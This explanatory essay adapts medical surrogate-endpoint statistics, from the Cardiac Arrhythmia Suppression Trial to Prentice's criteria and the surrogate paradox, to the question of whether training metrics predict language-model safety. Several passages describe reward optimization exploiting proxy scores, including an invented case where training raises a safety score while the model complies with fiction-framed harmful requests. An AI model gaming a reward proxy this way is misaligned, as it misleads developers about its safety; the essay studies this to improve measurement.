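# When training metrics can stand in for safety outcomes

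## Surrogate endpoints and the metrics recorded during training

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, called the true endpoint, because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. In medicine, for example, blood pressure can be a surrogate for stroke. Developers of language models make a similar substitution when they treat training metrics such as loss or reward as signs of how safely the finished model will behave. Medical statisticians have developed tests for when such a substitution is sound, partly in response to cases where it failed. The standard example of such a failure is a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

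### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These ventricular premature beats often cause no symptoms, but survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had several drugs that suppressed the beats. It was reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives, but nobody had shown that they did.

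The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this, starting with a pilot study. The pilot enrolled 500 patients and showed that doctors could recruit such people, adjust their doses and keep them on treatment, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public record. It was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a planned 4,400 patients. In an initial open phase, doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and recorded whether the premature beats subsided. Patients whose beats subsided were then randomly assigned, double-blind, to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved on treatment in every patient in the comparison. Lecture slides from the University of Washington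 list a statistical boundary for stopping the trial early for benefit and an advisory one for harm.

By March 30, 1989, the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomized the 1,727 who responded. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7 percent) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0 percent), a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that April. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average follow-up of ten months.

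Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports excess mortality in the first 14 days of treatment. Over the longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40). The evidence of lasting harm is therefore much weaker for moricizine than for the other two drugs, though none of the three helped patients.

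It is still unclear why the drugs killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, review the proposed explanations. One is that the drugs slowed the electrical signal through the heart, which makes it easier for an impulse to circle back and re-excite the same tissue. Whatever the mechanism, counting premature beats did not capture its effect on survival. Lane and Tinker also describe a later trial of d-sotalol, a drug from a class meant to block such circling impulses by lengthening the time before heart tissue can fire again. That trial also ended early, after 5.0 percent of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1 percent on placebo.

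Across both parts of the arrhythmia trial, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, probably because easy suppression was a sign of a healthier heart. The relative risk was 0.59, or 0.66 after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Anyone who had looked only at the correlation between suppression and survival across patients would have concluded that the drugs worked.

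### How regulators grade surrogates

The working vocabulary comes from a joint group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, and the National Institutes of Health. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute, in a clinical trial, for a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives." It sorts surrogates into three grades by the strength of the evidence behind them:

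- A candidate surrogate endpoint is still under evaluation.
- A reasonably likely surrogate endpoint has a strong rationale, from biology or from population studies, but not enough clinical data to confirm it. It can support accelerated approval, under which a drug for a serious disease reaches patients before trials have confirmed its benefit.
- A validated surrogate endpoint has a clear mechanistic rationale and clinical data giving strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. A company can win ordinary approval on it, in a defined context, without a further study of the benefit itself.

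Blood pressure is an accepted example of a validated surrogate. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* cites many trials, using a range of medications, which showed that reducing systolic blood pressure reduced the risk of stroke. The range matters because if only one drug had lowered both blood pressure and strokes, the strokes might have fallen for some unrelated reason. Premature heartbeats never had this support. In 1987 they had the rationale of a reasonably likely surrogate, and the first large trial to test that rationale contradicted it. The working group's chapter *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) uses the arrhythmia trial to show that correlation across individuals is necessary but not sufficient for a validated surrogate, since a therapy can act through several mechanisms, some of them unforeseen.

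Surrogates are nevertheless routine in drug approval. By the FDA's count, 45 percent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of a surrogate. The "validated" label also guarantees less than its definition suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites reviews suggesting that many validated surrogates lack sufficient evidence of association with a clinical outcome, and notes that the FDA's public table of more than 200 accepted markers omits the strength of the evidence for each. Under the rules of its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA does remove a surrogate that once supported accelerated approval if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit.

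### The stages of training and their metrics

A training metric here is a number available while developers are training or selecting a model, before they know its safety outcome. Developers watch different numbers at different stages of training. The outline below follows Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the later stages.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers watch the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction.

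**Supervised fine-tuning.** The developers continue training on examples of instructions and good responses, to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers questions. They track the same loss as before, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

In **preference training**, people or other models compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is, or to train the language model directly, as in direct preference optimization. In both cases, they can track the reward margin, the gap between the scores assigned during training to the preferred and rejected responses.

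In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a reward model assigns the scores, developers track the average score. They usually also track the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and subtract a penalty for it from the reward. If a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems or code that must pass tests, developers track the task reward, such as the share of problems solved.

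At any of the later stages, developers may also compute a judge win rate. They have a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) answer a set of prompts, and another language model judges whether each answer is better than a baseline's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the checkpoint wins, and developers often use it to help decide which checkpoint to take forward.

Actual recipes are more complicated than this sequence. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. Some developers first train several specialist models and then distill them into one. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, was distilled from nine. Training a single finished model may therefore produce dozens of loss and reward curves.

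### Why developers use these numbers instead of safety outcomes

Training metrics are used in place of safety outcomes partly because they are easier to obtain. NIH gives a similar reason for using surrogate endpoints in medicine. Trials that use them are easier, faster and cheaper because they typically need fewer patients. Developers can record a model's loss or average reward at every training step with almost no extra work, but they can learn how often it misbehaves in deployment only after release, and only if someone monitors it.

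Serious outcomes are also hard to measure because they are rare. Even common diseases produce few events in a given year. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, a trial of blood-pressure treatment, doctors had to treat about 120 older adults for a year to prevent one stroke or coronary event. Serious harm from a language model may be far rarer per conversation. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 conversation in 100,000, and a change to training would halve that rate. A developer would need roughly 4.7 million conversations with each version of the model, and a reliable way to recognize the dangerous ones, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. By contrast, the developer can detect a modest change in average reward within an afternoon, using a few thousand responses.

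Some outcomes are also too dangerous to wait for. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, starts from consequences that nobody can safely test in reality. Kalai proposes evaluating the process that produces a model, by running that process in many simulated environments, as well as the single model that comes out. Medical trials similarly evaluate a treatment rather than the individual patients who receive it.

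### Training runs as clinical trials

To apply the medical tests, one needs to know what in training plays the part of the drug, the trial and the patient.

| In medicine | In training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | An intervention: a change to the data, method, reward or length of training | Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data |
| Trial | A comparison of runs with and without the change | Two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the added examples |
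| Patient | A response, a prompt or a seed | One answer to one test prompt |
| Surrogate endpoint | A training metric | Average reward-model score |
| True endpoint | The safety outcome | Rate of harmful answers in deployment |

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees its data. Two runs that differ only in seed are like two patients on the same drug.

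Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, draws much the same parallel for companies deciding whether to release a change to a product that relies on a language model, with each intervention "in the role of a trial." The outcome there is user behavior, not safety, but the same distinctions apply. A developer can show that an automatic judge agrees with people about single outputs, or that a benchmark ranks a set of models the way people do, but neither finding shows whether a change that raises the score will improve the outcome. Schultzberg argues that showing this requires a collection of past interventions whose effects on both the score and the outcome were measured. The usual evidence for a training metric resembles the first two findings. Much like premature heartbeats in 1987, the metric is a known correlate of the outcome, with little or no record of what happens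 when someone intervenes. The statistician Ross Prentice's criteria address a separate question, which is whether the metric accounts for the whole effect of an intervention within one experiment.

The parallel with clinical trials is imperfect in several ways, some of which favor training. A patient receives either the drug or the placebo, but a developer can give the same prompt to both versions of a model. With small models, a developer can also repeat the whole experiment at will, using new seeds and variations.

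Training runs for the largest models take so much computation that they can hardly be repeated. Lambert puts the pretraining of DeepSeek V3 at 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and the reinforcement learning that turned it into the reasoning model R1 at another 147,000. Even single experimental runs in research on scaling up reinforcement learning take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A comparison at this scale will often have only one run on each side. Even with a million responses from those runs, researchers may not be able to tell how much the result would vary with another random seed, just as measuring two patients' blood pressure a million times would reveal little about how a drug affects other patients. The alternative is to validate a metric on small models and assume that the relationship holds on large ones, which is like assuming that a surrogate endpoint validated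 in one population of patients holds in another.

The other weakness in the parallel is more serious, because training often optimizes the metric itself. A mild form of this occurs in medicine. The doctors in the arrhythmia trial adjusted treatment until the premature beats subsided, and so selected for the surrogate, but they were choosing among three drugs at a few doses. Reinforcement learning adjusts an enormous number of parameters toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including features of a response that help no one. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives this as the reason for penalties that keep the model near its starting point.

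A training metric can therefore support three increasingly strong claims. The first is that it correlates with safety across responses or models. The second is that changes in it predict changes in safety when developers alter the training. The third is that it still predicts them when developers train on the metric itself. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Developers partly control which claim they need, because a metric has to support the third only if they train on it, and the second is enough if they only monitor it. The forum post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* observes that many proxies for alignment are already part of the training objective, and that developers' ability to measure alignment afterward depends on what they leave out of training.

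## Testing a surrogate within one experiment

Suppose a developer trains a model with and without a change to the data, and measures both a training metric and a safety outcome on each version. In 1989 Prentice proposed criteria for judging, from a single experiment like this one, whether the metric could have served as a surrogate for the outcome. Prentice's definition requires that a comparison based on the surrogate would have led to the right conclusion about the intervention, while most definitions at the time required only that the surrogate correlate well with the outcome.

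### Prentice's criteria

Let Z be the intervention (1 with the change, 0 without), S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects T. Writing f(S | Z) for the distribution of S given Z, the definition is:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

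Under Prentice's definition, an intervention that leaves the surrogate unchanged must also leave the outcome unchanged, and vice versa. The definition covers only whether an effect exists. Prentice considered requiring information about the effect's size as well, but thought a purely qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

Because the definition includes Z, a measurement is a surrogate only for particular interventions. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when it compares drugs for high cholesterol. Similarly, a reward-model score might reliably help choose between two sets of refusal examples but not between two training methods.

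Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write the working criteria as four conditions:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The intervention affects the outcome.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The intervention affects the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Once S is known, Z adds nothing to the prediction of T.

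The fourth is the statistical form of full mediation, the condition that an intervention affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate. To see why it matters, write the distribution of outcomes as an average over the values of S, weighted by how often the intervention produces each value:

f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS.

Under the fourth criterion, Z drops out of the first factor. If the intervention also does not affect the surrogate, Z drops out of the second factor, and the right-hand side no longer depends on the intervention. An intervention that affects the outcome must therefore also affect the surrogate.

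The reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on T, also requires that S predict T. That is enough when S has two possible values, but not when it has three or more. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which the outcome occurs in 20, 50 and 80 percent of patients at the three levels of a surrogate. The treatment changes the surrogate a great deal by moving patients from the middle level toward both ends, yet the outcome occurs in 56 percent of patients with or without treatment. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation does not occur, and noted that anyone relying on this assumption has to justify it.

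### Why full mediation is so demanding

For training, the fourth criterion requires that two responses with the same reward score be equally likely to cause harm, whichever version of the model wrote them. The score must therefore capture every effect of the training change on safety.

Prentice showed how hard this is with breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, because otherwise screening could save lives among women who never meet it. It must also be narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

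Prentice ended the paper "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. One reason was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention group smoked less and had lower blood pressure and cholesterol than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. A more recent guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

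Much of the practical difficulty comes from how analysts test the fourth criterion. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (Roberts, Elliott and Taylor, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts fit one regression that predicts T from Z, fit another that adds S, and check whether the coefficient on Z falls to zero. A coefficient clearly different from zero in the second regression is evidence against the surrogate, but one that is not significantly different from zero may just mean that the experiment was too small.

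Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart at six months could stand in for losing three lines at one year. Interferon was harmful. It roughly doubled the odds of both losses (odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.93), and patients with the early loss had about 19 times the odds of the later one. Adjusting for the early loss reduced the odds ratio for interferon's effect on the later loss to 1.44, which was not significant (p = 0.34), so the surrogate passed all four tests.

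However, the data were also compatible with the early loss explaining none of the effect. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that with ten times as many patients and identical proportions, the analysis would have shown the early loss to be an incomplete surrogate. A candidate can therefore pass this test only because the trial is small, which makes the test a poor way to validate surrogates.

### The proportion explained

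Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect runs through the surrogate instead of testing whether all of it does. If β is the total effect of the intervention on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, then

proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β.

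A value of 1 means full mediation, and 0 means that adjusting for the surrogate made no difference. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower confidence limit exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men, the drug's total effect on coronary events was −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year reduced the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which is too wide to be useful, even though the trial was large and followed the men for an average of more than seven years.

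Dividing by β makes the estimate imprecise unless β is large relative to its standard error. In the cholestyramine trial, β was only about twice its standard error. In the cases Freedman and colleagues tabulate, a trial with that ratio has at most a 39 percent chance of showing that even a perfect surrogate explains more than half of the effect. At four standard errors, the chance rises to 92 percent in the most favorable case, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than three quarters is still only 25 percent. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who could estimate the effect on the true endpoint that precisely would have little need for a surrogate.

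The proportion explained is also not really a proportion, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives estimates from real data of 1.34 for time without disease progression as a surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer, and −0.94 for one psychiatric rating scale as a surrogate for another. In advanced colorectal cancer, the estimate was 0.51, but its interval ran from −4.97 to 5.99.

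The proportion explained is also flawed because it combines the correlation between S and T within each arm with the relative size of the effects on them. For normally distributed endpoints on a standard scale, it equals that correlation multiplied by the effect on S and divided by the effect on T. If the correlation is 0.5 and training moves the metric twice as far as the outcome, the proportion explained is 1. If training moves the metric three times as far, it is 1.5. The proportion rises as the metric moves further relative to the outcome, although that gives little reason to trust the metric more.

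Buyse and Molenberghs recommend separately reporting the correlation between surrogate and outcome after accounting for treatment, and the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the interferon trial, the relative effect was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. Using it to predict the effect of a new intervention requires assuming that the ratio stays constant, which Molenberghs compares to drawing a regression line through the origin and a single point.

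### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer has a set of prompts that ask for harmful help. For each prompt, T is the percentage of the model's answers that are refusals, and S is the average safety score that a reward model gives those answers. The developer adds new examples to the training data (Z = 1) and finds that the results follow the formula

T = 50 + 2S − 10Z.

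The new data raise the average score by 3 points, from 5 to 8.

| Version | Average safety score S | Refusal rate T |
|---|---|---|
| Original training (Z = 0) | 5 | 50 + 10 = 60% |
| With the new examples (Z = 1) | 8 | 50 + 16 − 10 = 56% |

With the new data, the score rises by 3 points but the refusal rate falls by 4. Within either version of the model, a prompt whose answers score one point higher has a refusal rate two points higher, so the score gain alone would predict a 6-point rise in refusals. The new data also lower the refusal rate by 10 points in a way the score does not reflect. For example, they might have taught the model to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction, which the reward model scores as harmless.

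The total effect is −4 and the effect after adjusting for the score is −10, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−10 / −4) = 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. It is hard to interpret a score that explains −150 percent of an effect. Small changes to the example produce very different values. If the new data lowered refusals by 5 points through routes other than the score, the total effect would be +1 and the proportion explained would be 6. At 6 points, the total effect would be zero and the proportion undefined. The measure stays between 0 and 1 only when the effect through the surrogate and the effect around it are in the same direction. That case is less worrying for safety work, which aims to catch training changes that improve a metric while doing damage elsewhere.

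### How a surrogate fails

The worked example shows one of several patterns that the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described in 1996. Fleming and Powers restate these patterns with newer cases in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012).

The surrogate may not be on the causal path. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because a high level of virus both lowers the count and infects the child. Raising the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, a drug that stimulates these cells, would not change the level of virus and so would not protect the baby. A safety score that rewards a cautious tone could fail in the same way if careful models tend to sound cautious but adopting that tone does not make a model careful.

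The surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths from the treatment to the outcome. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine prevented 85 percent of cases and another 58 percent, but the weaker vaccine produced the better response on two leading antibody measures. The stronger one contained additional components, which probably protected children in a way those measures didn't capture. A surrogate can also fail to show a benefit for this reason. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measure of how well cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using that measure as the trial's main endpoint. Similarly, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable,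 can reduce misbehavior elsewhere without lowering the task reward.

Finally, the intervention may have side effects that bypass the surrogate, as the drugs in the arrhythmia trial probably did. Fleming and Powers describe a trial that closely resembles the invented example. It compared a high and a standard dose of epoetin, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. In each arm, a 10-point rise in hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30 percent, partly by making blood clots more likely.

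Even a surrogate on the main causal path can mislead about how large or lasting an effect must be to change the outcome. At 90 minutes, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase had opened blocked arteries in 60 percent of heart attack patients, against 45 percent for alteplase. Yet in a trial of 15,000 patients, mortality at 30 days was slightly higher with reteplase (7.43 against 7.22 percent). A second look at the earlier data showed that alteplase had opened arteries in more patients at 30 minutes.

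### Principal stratification and causal necessity

Prentice's fourth criterion compares patients in the two arms who have the same value of S. This can be misleading even in a randomized trial, because the treatment influences who has that value. In the invented example, a score of 8 is ordinary for the new version, but the original version might reach it only on the most blatantly harmful prompts. Comparing the two versions at a score of 8 would then mean comparing ordinary prompts with blatant ones.

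In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this, which the methods review *Informed decision-making* summarizes. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two potential outcomes, T(0) and T(1). Frangakis and Rubin group patients by the pair S(0), S(1) and call the groups principal strata. The treatment cannot change which stratum a patient belongs to, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is a fair causal comparison.

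Their main requirement is causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect the outcome T only if it affects the surrogate S. To test this, one checks that T has the same distribution with and without treatment among patients whose surrogate would be the same either way (S(0) = S(1)). *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on identifying such groups of patients, adds that if a surrogate is good, the treatment should also have some effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it changes.

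Nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same patient, so medical researchers have to rely on assumptions. A developer can estimate both values for a prompt by sampling many answers to it from each version of the model. If the refusal rate falls on prompts whose average score did not change, causal necessity fails for those two checkpoints. The developer should use one batch of answers to sort the prompts and a fresh batch to measure refusals, so that chance variation in the first batch doesn't affect both steps.

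*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim to the principal-stratification criterion. One surrogate satisfies the criterion but is useless for prediction, and another reliably predicts the treatment's effect but fails the criterion.

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, and Prentice's fourth criterion holds. The treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but 23.5 percent of individuals do worse because of it. A clinical trial cannot measure that percentage without further assumptions. With a language model, a developer can at least list the prompts on which the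 new version refuses less often.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst case the "surrogate paradox," in which an intervention improves the surrogate, the surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the intervention worsens the outcome. They showed that this can happen under any standard definition of a surrogate, including the strictest, a "strong surrogate," through which the intervention's whole causal effect passes.

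Their illustration uses invented numbers for a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats. Yin and colleagues reproduce it. Here S = 1 means that the irregular beats have stopped, and the drug affects survival only by stopping them. The population contains two hidden groups:

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Beats stop without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Beats stop with the drug | 79% | 99% |
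| Survival if beats continue | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if beats stop | 98% | 99% |

On average, the drug raises the chance that the beats stop by 62 percentage points, and stopping the beats raises survival by 30 points. But the drug lowers survival by 5 points, because it stops the beats mainly in people who would have survived anyway and makes the beats less likely to stop in people whose survival depends on stopping them.

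The surrogate in this example fails Prentice's fourth criterion even though the drug acts only through the surrogate. Among patients whose beats continue, 97 percent survive without the drug and about 10 percent survive with it. The rates differ because the untreated patients in this comparison are nearly all from the resilient group, while most of the treated ones are from the vulnerable group. Hidden differences between patients can also mask an effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes, citing Pearl, that adjusting for a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

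The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. The treatment may have a negative effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. The association between surrogate and outcome may be due to confounding, meaning that something else drives both. Or the treatment may change the surrogate for different people than those for whom the surrogate changes the outcome. VanderWeele calls this last problem a lack of transitivity, and the table of heart patients is an example of it.

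Other statisticians have looked for conditions that rule out the paradox and can be checked with observed data. Ma and colleagues describe two that Wu and others proposed in 2011. The average outcome must rise with S in at least one arm, and at every value of S the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated group. If both hold and the treatment also shifts the whole distribution of S upward, the average outcome cannot get worse. The invented refusal example violates the second condition, since the new version's refusal rate is 10 points lower at every score. But checking these conditions requires outcomes from both arms, and those outcomes can be compared directly without a surrogate.

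Yin and colleagues' method requires outcome data only from the untreated group. For a strong surrogate, they derive how large the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome must be to rule out the paradox. In the heart-drug example, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the actual effect is 30, so an analyst using their rule would not have declared the drug safe. The rule is stricter than checking whether the effect is positive, but it requires knowing that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and how large the surrogate's causal effect is, and developers know neither for most training metrics.

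### What a training experiment can check

A developer can estimate the effects on S and T without confounding by assigning random seeds to the two versions and training each several times. Precise estimates also require relatively few answers when the outcome is common. The developer in the invented example would need about 4,900 answers from each version to estimate the 4-point fall in refusals with a standard error of 1 point, before allowing for variation between seeds. Measuring very rare harms still requires millions of answers.

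With enough data, a developer can use a more informative test of the fourth criterion. The developer sets a margin in advance, such as 1 percentage point of refusals, and checks whether the confidence interval for the remaining effect of Z lies entirely within it. The usual test checks only whether that effect differs significantly from zero, so a small experiment can pass by default. The same experiment would fail the margin test because its confidence interval would be too wide.

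VanderWeele's question about transitivity is the easiest to investigate, because both versions can answer the same prompts. The developer can see whether the score rises on the kinds of prompt where a higher score goes with more refusals. The developer can only partly check for confounding. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers to one prompt removes differences between prompts, but the answers will still differ in length, tone and many other respects, any of which may influence both the score and the harm.

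It is harder to learn whether an effect bypasses the surrogate, because developers usually cannot set S independently. They can change a reward score, for example, only by changing the response or the scoring rule, and changing the rule after training changes only the score. Stopping both training runs at the same score does not solve the problem, because one run may be longer than the other, and training length can also affect safety. Developers can also detect a harmful side effect only in outcomes that someone measured. They can still change the score in many different ways, such as by using other data, methods or reward models, and check whether safety changes with it each time.

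## Testing a surrogate across many experiments

A single experiment measures an intervention's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, but it cannot show how much the relationship between the two effects varies across interventions. In the late 1990s, statisticians therefore began to combine trials, treating each trial as one data point. If trials with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome, researchers can predict a new trial's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

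### Pairs of effects

To judge whether CD4 counts could stand in for AIDS or death, Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, collected 15 trials of HIV drugs, which together gave 24 comparisons between treatments. For each comparison they estimated the effect on the average CD4 count after six months and the effect on the rate of AIDS or death over two years. They then fitted a line:

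effect on outcome = α + β × (effect on surrogate) + deviation.

If β is zero, the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome. The deviations measure how far the true effects in individual trials are from the line. If they were all zero, the effect on the surrogate would predict the effect on the outcome exactly. The intercept α should be zero, because otherwise treatments that leave the surrogate unchanged would still tend to change the outcome.

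The HIV trials fitted this pattern fairly well. The intercept was compatible with zero, and larger gains in CD4 cells went with fewer cases of AIDS or death. Daniels and Hughes also left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others. All 24 results were consistent with the predictions, but this was a weak test because 23 of the 24 prediction intervals were wide enough to include zero effect.

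Earlier analyses of single trials were less favorable, suggesting that CD4 counts explained at most about 30 percent of the effect of the drug zidovudine. Daniels and Hughes point out that both findings can be true. A surrogate can predict drugs' effects well across trials even if the drugs work largely through other routes, as long as the share of the effect that runs through the surrogate is similar for every drug.

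Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, defined separate measures for the association across patients and the association across trials. Both are squared correlations, which run from 0 to 1:

unit-level R² = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT)

trial-level R² = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

In the unit-level formula, σ_SS and σ_TT are the variances of S and T across patients, and σ_ST is their covariance, after removing differences between trials and between treatments. In the trial-level formula, d_aa and d_bb are the variances across trials of the true effects on S and on T, and d_ab is the covariance of those effects.

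Buyse and colleagues applied these measures to four trials that compared two drug combinations in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. Because four trials are too few, they split the two larger ones by treatment center, which gave 50 units. The time until the cancer progressed was a strong surrogate for survival, with a unit-level R² of 0.89 and a trial-level R² of 0.94. Using it would save little time, however, because most patients died within a year of progression. All 50 units compared the same two combinations, so the result is weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

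Splitting trials this finely also adds noise. The same patients provide the data for both effects, so if one arm of a small center happens to get healthier patients, the two estimates shift together and look more closely related than the true effects are. A model that separates this noise from true differences between centers gave nearly the same trial-level R² (0.95), but the standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

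Buyse and colleagues returned to the macular degeneration trial, in which early loss of vision had passed all four of Prentice's criteria. This time they used the change in eyesight at six months as a surrogate for the change at one year, and treated each of the trial's 36 centers as a separate trial. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the unit-level R² was 0.48, both of which they judged too low for a reliable surrogate.

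### Thresholds for accepting a surrogate

A regulator needs more than a high R² to draw a conclusion from a new trial. One can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real improvement in the true endpoint at a stated confidence. Daniels and Hughes estimated something similar for CD4 counts. At the precision typical of their trials, a drug had to raise the average count by about 30 or 40 cells per cubic millimeter before a clinical benefit was reasonably certain. A gain of 40 cells predicted a 29 percent lower rate of AIDS or death, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 47 percent. A gain of 20 cells was compatible with no benefit. Only 8 of the 24 comparisons showed a gain of 30 cells or more.

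Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has published cut-offs for r, the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* reports that IQWiG rates the association as high if the lower confidence limit of r is at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72), and low if the upper limit is below 0.7 (R² of about 0.49). *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* reports that IQWiG proposes using the surrogate threshold effect for surrogates that meet neither cut-off. A trial can then still support a conclusion about the outcome if its effect on the surrogate is large enough.

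*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls these cut-offs arbitrary. A lung cancer analysis, *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, counts any R² above 0.5 as good. The FDA has no official cut-off, according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026).

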